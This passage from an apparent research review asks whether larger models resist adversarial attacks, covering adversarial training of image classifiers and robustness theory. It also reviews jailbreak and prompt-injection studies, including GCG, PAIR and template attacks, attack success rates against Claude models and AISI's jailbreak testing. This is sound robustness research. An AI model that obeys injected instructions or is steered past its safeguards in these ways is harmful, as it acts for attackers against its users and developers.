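To estimate how often this happens, three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set was 90.46%. This is close to the plateau in the scaling law, which the team had fitted without human data.

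They also used GPT-4 as a fourth judge, and called an image valid if two of the four judges labelled it correctly or if one person did with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. The remaining invalid images showed nothing recognizable.

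Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%, but the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid images are a reason not to expect a score of 100%, but they don't explain why networks do so much worse than people. The comparison somewhat favors people because the attacks were aimed at the network. The human average also comes from only three researchers, which is a very small sample.

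### Why weak attacks are misleading

A reported robust accuracy is only an upper limit on a model's real robustness, because a stronger attack could lower it. Weak attacks can even make the less robust of two models look more robust.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compares medium and large versions of a transformer called XCiT. Under a ten-step attack, the large model was slightly more accurate, at 52.2% against 51.5%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the medium model's. The training had used a one-step attack. Training the large model with a two-step attack instead raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.6%, above the medium model's. Anyone relying on the ten-step attack would have wrongly concluded that the first large model's size made it more robust.

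This can happen because of gradient masking. A model can learn, or a defense can create, a loss surface where the gradient is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction. An attacker who follows the gradient then misses adversarial examples that exist nearby. One warning sign is a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box attack, since a white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has and should do at least as well. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that screens for signs like this and flags a model when the two results differ by more than 0.15.

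Preprocessing defenses are especially hard to judge. *Dithering Defense* reduced images to a few colour levels before giving them to DINOv2, whose score under one strong attack recovered to 72% for the small model, 83% for the medium one and 89% for the large one. This increase is not clear evidence that size helps, because the attack was oblivious, meaning it ignored the dithering. Rounding colours gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but an attacker who knew about it could get around this by substituting a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

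An attack designed around a particular defense in this way is called an adaptive attack. AutoAttack isn't adaptive in this sense, since it runs the same four attacks on every model, but it is much stronger than the attacks many researchers had used. *RobustBench*, which introduced the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures in the original publications. The leaderboard's maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks, because a defense could be tuned to resist AutoAttack specifically. They warn in the documentation that defenses with certain features, such as an optimization loop that runs during classification, often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

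### The best current results

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026. The best CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 71% in 2023. The best ImageNet model had 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. The newest models dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect later progress.

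Both leaders use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that requires no extra training data or larger model. After adversarial training, it adds a step before each activation function that replaces any value close to that feature's average with the average. This removes small fluctuations that an attacker might exploit. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% network, so the method seems to add about 1.6 points. The step also flattens the gradient near the average, which is a good reason to test these models with adaptive attacks.

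In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a higher ImageNet figure that is not on the leaderboard. They adversarially trained a billion-parameter transformer on more than a billion web images, and it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 83.9% on ordinary images. To save compute, they trained mostly on small images with a one- or two-step attack, then finished with a much shorter period on full-size images with a three-step attack.

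Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the ImageNet models on the leaderboard were on average 8.5 points less accurate on such images than conventionally trained models with the same architecture.

### Size, data and adversarial training compared

Wang, Li and colleagues also ran the experiments that best separate the effect of model size from that of data. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under a 20-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size. "Images seen" includes repeats during the main stage of training.

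| Model | Data added to ImageNet's 1.3 million images | Images seen | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 789 million | 60.5% |
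| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

On the original dataset, going from the smallest model to the largest added 2.4 points and took about eleven times as much compute. Almost all of that gain came from moving up to ViT-L. ViT-L gained 1.4 points from more varied data, even when it saw the same number of images, and another 2.2 from longer training on the larger dataset. ViT-H beat ViT-L by only 0.2 points on the original dataset, but by 2.2 once both models had the larger one. Altogether, more data and longer training improved ViT-L by 7.5 points and ViT-H by 13.3. The training settings for ViT-H differed slightly, so these comparisons aren't exact, but they are consistent with the CIFAR-10 studies, in which a larger model needed more data to be much more robust.

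Robust vision-language encoders show a similar pattern. Earlier researchers briefly trained OpenAI's CLIP on adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs and got 35.4% or 42.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, depending on the method. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained on adversarial images from the start, using DataComp-1B, and reached 60.0%. Their model was also larger, so size probably accounts for some of the difference. But a larger encoder doesn't always do better. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports lower ImageNet accuracy for the ViT-g/14 version of CLIP, possibly because its training used smaller batches. The paper also reports that protecting the image encoder did not protect the text encoder, and that CLIP resisted attacks on both images and text only after adversarial training of both encoders.

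At 4/255 on ImageNet, adversarial training accounts for roughly the first 50 points of robust accuracy, since undefended models start near zero. More data and longer training have added about another 7 to 13 points. Larger model size has added about 2 points by itself, or somewhat more when the data grows with it. These shares depend on the order in which the changes are made, because size and data increase each other's effect. But the undefended encoders in the similarity studies, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, were trained on enormous amounts of ordinary data without adversarial training, and they have almost no robustness at these budgets.

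## Do larger language models resist adversarial attack better?

Larger language models are often harder to attack than smaller ones, but the effect is weak and depends on the task. Adversarial training helps much more, as it does for vision models. The leading commercial systems have become far harder to misuse, and the evidence suggests this is mainly due to targeted defensive work, with general capability contributing only a little.

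### Models without safety training

The main study of this question is by Howe and colleagues. They replaced the final layer of Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with one that sorts texts into two classes, then trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the originals because the new layer is smaller, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive (IMDB), picking the more helpful of two replies, picking the more harmless of two replies, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer (WordLength).

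Simple classification suits the question because even a tiny model can do it well. Before any attack, the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly and the largest 99%, so a difference in basic ability can't explain a gap between them under attack.

Larger models resisted the gradient-guided attack GCG much better on some tasks and no better on others. On IMDB, attack success fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On WordLength, size made no difference. On Spam, robustness improved over the whole range of sizes, but a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on early results from the same project, Gleave (2024) reported that attack success on Spam fell from roughly 90% to 10%, but called the effect weak because it took a thousandfold increase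 in size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on IMDB and on picking the more harmless reply, but not on Spam.

Some of this unevenness is due to chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) took copies of Pythia models saved during the last 3% of pretraining and trained each copy on the same tasks. Copies of the same model differed widely in how often attacks succeeded. Chance differences, including the random seed, could outweigh the effect of a twofold change in size and sometimes a tenfold one. This is probably because training can reach many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, only some of which resist attack. Two copies saved so close together presumably represent ordinary text in almost the same way, although nobody measured this. If so, models with very similar representations can differ considerably in robustness.

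Studies of other models don't show a dependable benefit from size either. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven small open models and found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger ones, but with only seven models the correlation (−0.64) isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). Attacks also succeeded twice as often on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters as on a Llama model with 3 billion. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a reward model, which scores other models' answers. The middle size, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack succeeded more often as size increased.

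*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) extended the range of model sizes to a trillion parameters. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded at least 97% of the time against both the smallest model tested, with 12 billion parameters, and the largest. These rates are too close to 100% to show which model is more robust, but a trillion parameters was not enough to stop this attack.

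The clearest trend in favor of size came from models that had already been through safety training. Howe and colleagues put harmful questions to the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and counted only the questions a model had refused before the attack. Each model was more robust than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues suspect the larger models had learned more from their safety training, since larger models also learned faster in the adversarial training experiments.

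### Adversarial training

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. Five rounds cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

Adversarial training took little compute compared with making a model larger. On Spam, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

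In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more compute. If one model is ten times the size of another and needs half as many examples, it needs five times the compute. The larger model would still be the better choice if examples were scarce, as they are when people write the attacks by hand. But large and small models improved at similar rates, so a larger model kept any lead it started with but didn't extend it.

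A developer can't know in advance which attacks a model will face, so it also matters whether the robustness gained in training carries over to new attacks. Howe and colleagues found that larger models generalized better from the attacks they had trained on, but only to fairly similar ones. When the researchers moved the attack slightly within the prompt, the larger models kept most of their new robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. After a bigger change, no model reliably kept its robustness.

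### Who gains from more compute?

The smooth rise in attack success with the attacker's compute has a simple form. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's compute, Howe and colleagues found that

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\approx B\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $B$ and $a$ depend on the model, task and attack. The left-hand side is the odds of success. If $a$ were 0.5, quadrupling the compute would double the odds, taking a success rate of 50% to 67%. Larger models often had a smaller $a$, so extra compute did less for the attacker. This wasn't just because larger models cost more to run, since the comparison measured $\kappa$ as a fraction of each model's pretraining compute. There were exceptions, however. Under GCG, size had little effect on $a$ for the password and word-length tasks, and under a second attack, Spam showed the opposite trend.

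Defenders can spend more as well. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2% after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. We can write this as

$$A=c\,D^{s},\qquad s<1,$$

where $D$ is the defender's compute, $A$ is the attacker's, and $c$ sets the height of the line.

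If $s=0.7$, for example, then each time the defender doubles $D$, the attacker needs only $2^{0.7}\approx1.6$ times as much compute to succeed as often as before. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute, but the attacker needs only $2^{7}=128$ times as much. If the attacker's compute had also grown 1,024-fold, it would be eight times what the attack requires.

For a model of fixed size, more adversarial training increases the compute needed to attack it, but by a smaller proportion than it increases the compute used to defend it. The defender can catch up only if $c$ rises, and it did rise with model size, meaning that attacks on larger models needed more compute relative to what the defender had used. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model could eventually take more compute than defending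 it.

This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models tested are tiny by current standards and the slopes were less favorable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The project's account of the balance between attack and defense has also changed. In the 2024 talk, Gleave said that doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute an attacker needs, which would be a slope of about 1, and that the balance didn't change much with model size. Defense took orders of magnitude more compute than attack.

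Comparing the two totals may make the defender's position look worse than it is. The attacker's total covers an attack on one input, whereas adversarial training is done once and protects the model on every later input. A developer facing millions of attempts could reasonably spend far more than any one attacker. But an attack that works once may work again on other inputs with almost no extra work.

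### Attacks that cost more but still succeed

Most evaluations allow a fixed number of attempts and report how many attacks succeed, which can hide large differences in effort. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time against one model and a quarter of the time against another, ten attempts will break the first model 99.9% of the time and the second 94% of the time. These rates are close, but the attacker needs an average of two attempts to break the first model and four to break the second. If the second model also costs three times as much to run, breaking it costs six times as much on average. Even so, the extra cost offers almost no protection against an attacker willing to pay it, who would break the second model 99.7% of the time with twenty attempts.

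Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, directly measured how much computation attacks need. They ran three attacks on chat models using 200 harmful requests, added up the computing operations each attack used, and recorded the average at the point where half the requests had succeeded. GCG is the gradient attack from the earlier experiments, PAIR uses a second language model as the attacker, and JailBroken uses ready-made templates. The table gives this average in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

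| Qwen2.5 model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7; 81% | 33.9; 97% | 13.4; 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |

PAIR took two and a half times as much effort against the largest model as against the smallest, yet it still succeeded 97% of the time. JailBroken followed a similar pattern. Only GCG became much less successful as models grew, but it ran for just ten steps. Howe and colleagues allowed up to 128, so GCG's 73% success rate probably understates how often it would succeed with more steps.

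Most of the twentyfold rise in GCG's compute comes from the size of the target model. The largest of these models is about 15 times the size of the smallest, and nearly all of GCG's compute goes to running the target model, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for any extra steps. This agrees with Howe and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps to break, although larger Pythia models did take more. The extra compute may deter some attackers, but it isn't evidence that the larger model is more robust at recognizing harmful requests.

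Training made far more difference than size in these experiments. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3 at four stages of training, all with 8 billion parameters. The JailBroken attack succeeded every time on the base model and 50% of the time after training on example answers. Its success rate then rose to 67% after preference training and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The rate varied by 50 percentage points across these stages, compared with 5 points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

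Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. Extra safety training cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks written in natural language, which look nothing like the strings GCG finds. An automated judge decided whether each attack had worked, so small differences in these rates may not mean much, but the largest ones are hard to dismiss.

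### More reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason longer before it answers has improved robustness more reliably than making the model larger, at least when it has a clear rule to apply. In experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, the attacks that almost stopped working with more reasoning were mainly on tasks of this kind. In one task, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, a model had to answer questions from a web page containing planted instructions.

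For requests for harmful help, however, the attacker could often find a wording that the rules didn't clearly forbid the model to answer, and more reasoning didn't close this gap. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety policy to the law. More time to think can help a judge apply the law correctly, but it can't remove loopholes in the law.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues found the same division in 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Raising the reasoning budget from 100 tokens to 16,000 increased the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to about 75%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests regardless of the budget.

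Their finding that longer reasoning hurts when attackers can read it came from checking the reasoning itself as well as the final answer. With the larger budget, the share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B kept a planted instruction out of its reasoning fell from about 90% to under 20%. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each token of reasoning carries a small chance $p$ of including something the attacker wants, the chance that it appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

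$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The harm depends on the attacker's aim. A password in the reasoning is a serious leak if the attacker can read it, while a planted instruction that the model mentions and then ignores may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because a model that uses tools while it reasons may act on an instruction before it gives a final answer.

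Reasoning has helped less against altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* notes that in Zaremba and colleagues' image experiments, even the largest reasoning budget reduced attack success only from 46% to 39%. To find out why, the paper compares three related vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. Under attack, their average scores across four image captioning and question-answering tests were 1, 20 and 62.

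The team then told each model to ignore any text in an image, while an attacker altered the pixels to make the model repeat that text. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the attacker's words. The instruction raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust model. It didn't help the least robust model, and the attack succeeded outright. Differences in model size didn't explain the pattern.

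Their explanation is that a model can follow an instruction about an image only if it still represents the image reasonably well. If that is right, extra reasoning can help when the representation is robust but can't do much to repair one that the attacker has corrupted. Robust representations would then matter even for models that reason at length before answering.

### Frontier systems

Attacks on commercial language models mostly take two forms. A jailbreak gets a model to help with requests its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection puts instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user.

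Jailbreaks have become much harder to find, but the UK's AI Security Institute had still broken every model it tried in two years of testing, according to Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). One model took the team about 10 minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

Davies attributes this mainly to the companies' investment in defences, such as extra training against attacks and separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security firm Gray Swan, more capable models did tend to be slightly more robust. But scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097).

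Comparing attacks on a single model is more informative because size and capability can't explain any difference. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The company had put its effort into preventing biological misuse. Hours of work are a rough measure, as Davies says, because they depend on the testers' skill and the attacks they already know, but these differences are too large to be mostly noise.

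The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, while rival models had rates as high as 92%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that the model resists some attacks consistently, so trying again doesn't always help.

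The setting matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card, where Anthropic describes its tests. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The model was using extended thinking in this test, but the additional reasoning did not prevent these failures.

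Later models have improved on some of these measures. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, though it did about as well as earlier models on other tests of attacks against agents. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Mythos 5.1 was also more capable than its predecessors in most areas, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

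A system's robustness also isn't the same as its model's. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical parameters, but Fable has stricter safeguards around requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November. The safeguards can also hand a conversation to a different model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered queries on certain topics, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

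An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon from Fable therefore has to get past the filters as well as the model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. That is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that the model represents harmful requests more robustly. The prompt-injection result for Mythos 5.1 is better evidence about the model, because Mythos has fewer safeguards around it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Anthropic changes how it trains its models between releases.

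## Does convergence give a reason to expect robustness?

Convergence alone gives little reason to expect robustness, because separately trained models can converge on a solution that is easy to attack. The proposed causes of convergence give slightly more reason, since some might also remove the cues that attackers exploit. But experiments on image classifiers suggest that many of these cues are real patterns in the data, so training only for accuracy would tend to preserve them.

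### Why the two might go together

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why representations might converge. One is that models now train on more tasks. Many representations are good enough to tell cats from dogs, but far fewer also support recognizing breeds, judging distances and writing captions, so two models that can do all of this have fewer ways to differ. More data narrows the options in the same way, because the representation has to account for each additional example.

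Another reason for convergence is capacity. If one representation is the best possible for a given objective, small models may be unable to express it, and each may learn a different approximation. Larger models can get closer to the optimum, which makes their representations more similar to one another.

That argument is incomplete, because a larger model can also fit the same data in more ways. To complete it, Huh and colleagues appeal to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to find simple fits, which they expect to grow stronger with size. Part of this bias may come from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training.

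They also expect models to make fewer false statements as they approach a shared model of reality, if the training data are diverse enough. We can extend the argument to robustness. A model that recognizes boats partly by the water around them will make mistakes once its data include boats in garages, so further training should make it rely less on water. It should also come to rely less on small pixel patterns that happen to accompany boats in one dataset. If the model relied only on the real structure of boats, an attacker could fool it only by changing what the picture shows.

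This argument holds only if the structure of the world is what makes models converge. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared habits and hardware could also be making models alike, and that special-purpose systems may rely on shortcuts detached from reality.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, quotes a 2018 exchange on a related question between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", odd inputs on which they give unintended answers, however much computing power anyone could realistically use. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger model than classifying most natural images correctly. In addition to size, he was relying on adversarial training, which he guessed would probably work given enough capacity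 and data.

### Fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters

A theorem that Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 gives one reason to think capacity matters. A model is smooth if small changes to its input can cause only small changes to its output. Its steepest slope, $L$, measures how far it falls short of this. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples, each with $d$ input values, so closely that it has memorized some of the random errors in their labels. Under certain assumptions about the data and the model, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

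$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Roughly $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ training examples of $d$ values each, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The lower limit on the slope is ten times higher for a network with 1.5 million parameters than for one with 154 million. For ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, $nd$ is about 200 billion, although the effective figure is probably lower because real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways.

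A model that memorizes noise needs enough parameters to be smooth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training a larger model will find the smooth fit. The theorem also doesn't cover models that never memorize the noise in their data, which may include many large models that see most examples only a few times.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that training can produce a steep function even when a smooth one would solve the task. The task was to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on 10,000 of these images. After one pass through them, it was robust too. After more training, with the same number of parameters, it reached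 99.9% accuracy on the training images, wrong labels included, but a change of 0.01 per pixel now reversed its prediction on almost every test image.

### Features that share too few dimensions

A separate capacity argument concerns the width of the representation. Networks seem to encode many features as directions in the space of their activations. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit more if they overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once.

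An attacker can make them do harm. If feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$ and has direction $v_i$, of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\langle v_i,v_j\rangle .$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "toaster" by 0.05. Activating each by 0.1 adds $200\times0.1\times0.05=1$ to the toaster reading, as much as fully activating the toaster feature would, although no single feature has changed much.

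Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on toy networks in 2022. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the test by training 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, varying how often each feature was active. When features were active less often, the networks packed in more of them and were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing.

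The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis found that a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18 models more accurately than those of ordinary ones. They take this as a sign of less superposition. But they had no way to reduce superposition in a real network, so they couldn't test whether doing so would make it robust.

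Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the number of available dimensions. In small synthetic networks with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the readout, and measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so these overlaps can't fully explain the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

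One of their results may weaken the argument from convergence. In a network without any narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay is a possible source of simplicity bias, so a pressure that makes models more alike might also make their features interfere more. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlation measures how well interference explains the attacks, not how often they succeed.

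Larger models have wider representations, which ought to help if the number of features stays the same. But the number of features probably grows too, since larger models encode information about more things. Even at the output, Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens.

### Agreement on ordinary inputs leaves the rest open

Convergence isn't necessary for robustness. Suppose that no change within the attacker's budget can move a model's representation of an image by more than some distance $r$, and that the readout gives the same answer everywhere within $r$ of the original representation. Then the attacker can't change the answer. Neither condition depends on any other model, so a model could meet both even if its representations were unlike any other model's.

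It isn't sufficient either, because similarity scores depend only on the inputs in the collection. Take a model with representation $f$ and a collection $S$ of 1,000 photographs, and build a second model with

$$g(x)=f(x)+c\,\operatorname{dist}(x,S)\,v ,$$

where $\operatorname{dist}(x,S)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest photograph in the collection, $v$ is any direction of length 1, and $c$ is any number. The added term is zero for every photograph in $S$, so the two models have identical representations there and get a perfect score on every measure. But if an attacker moves a cat photograph slightly, by a distance of 0.01, the added term has length $0.01c$. With a large $c$ and a direction $v$ that leads towards toasters, the second model is very fragile, whether or not the first is.

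It is fair to object that nobody would train such a model, and that testing it on a few new photographs would expose it. Two models that agree on a random sample of photographs probably agree on most others from the same source. But adversarial examples make up a negligible share of that source, so two models could agree on practically every ordinary photograph and still differ on adversarial examples. Nakkiran makes a similar point about individual features, noting that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

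Trained networks can have hidden errors of this sort without anyone putting them there. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to classify points by which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres they lay on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random points, yet its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place along most axes. Each sphere still had points that the network would assign to the other, but random testing had never found them.

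So convergence could bring robustness only indirectly, if models converge on a robust solution. Whether they do depends on the data.

### When the best classifier is fragile

A small example adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how this goes wrong. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Another 10,000 features are much weaker predictors of the label. Given the label, each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1.

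A weak feature is almost useless by itself, giving the right label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The best possible classifier adds up the evidence from every feature:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=2.94\,x_1+0.06\sum_{i=2}^{10001}x_i .$$

It outputs +1 if the result is positive and −1 otherwise, and is right about 99.95% of the time. When the true label is +1, the weak features contribute about +18 on average, which easily outweighs the strong feature when the two have opposite signs.

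An attacker who can shift every weak feature by up to 0.06 can change each mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the weak features' average combined contribution from +18 to −18. Each weak feature normally varies by about 1, so the shift is hard to notice in any one of them. The strong feature contributes at most 2.94, far too little to offset the change.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
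|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best possible classifier | 99.95% | 0.58% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Every model that trains well on these data will converge on the second row. These models will all compute the same evidence for each input, so they will agree completely and all fail under the same attack.

The causes of convergence don't make this classifier more robust. More data or a larger model only brings it closer to the optimum, and a simplicity bias wouldn't steer it away, because the optimum is a weighted sum. Training on other tasks might lead a model to represent $x_1$ better, but the most accurate readout for this label would still use the weak features. The capacity arguments don't apply either, because the classifier needs only 10,001 weights and each feature has its own input, so the features don't interfere with each other.

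Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of $e$ has an accuracy of at most $19e$ under this attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. They also proved that when the weak features have a mean of 0.04 or more, adversarial training leads a simple linear classifier to rely on the strong feature. Which classifier is better depends on whether someone will tamper with the inputs, and ordinary training data contain no information about that.

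There are two good objections to drawing lessons from this example. First, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the shift doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. Someone who knew how the data arise, and saw only the altered features, would consider the opposite label millions of times more likely. On this view, the attacker has changed the correct answer, and the classifier is right to change its prediction. I think the example still holds if something other than the features determines the label. For instance, if $y$ records whether the camera was pointing at a cat, editing the pixels afterwards doesn't change $y$.

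The other objection is that real images may not be like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that images from different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust, so the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. If so, accurate models don't have to be fragile, but accuracy still doesn't guarantee robustness, because several classifiers may be equally accurate and training may favour a fragile one. Convergence could then mean that different models learn similarly fragile classifiers.

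### Non-robust features in real photographs

Experiments can test whether real images contain anything like the 10,000 weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known ones in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature $f$ useful if it is correlated with the label, so that the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can bring that average down to zero or below. In the example above, a shift of 0.06 lowers the average from 0.03 to −0.03 for each weak feature, but only from 0.90 to 0.84 for the strong feature.

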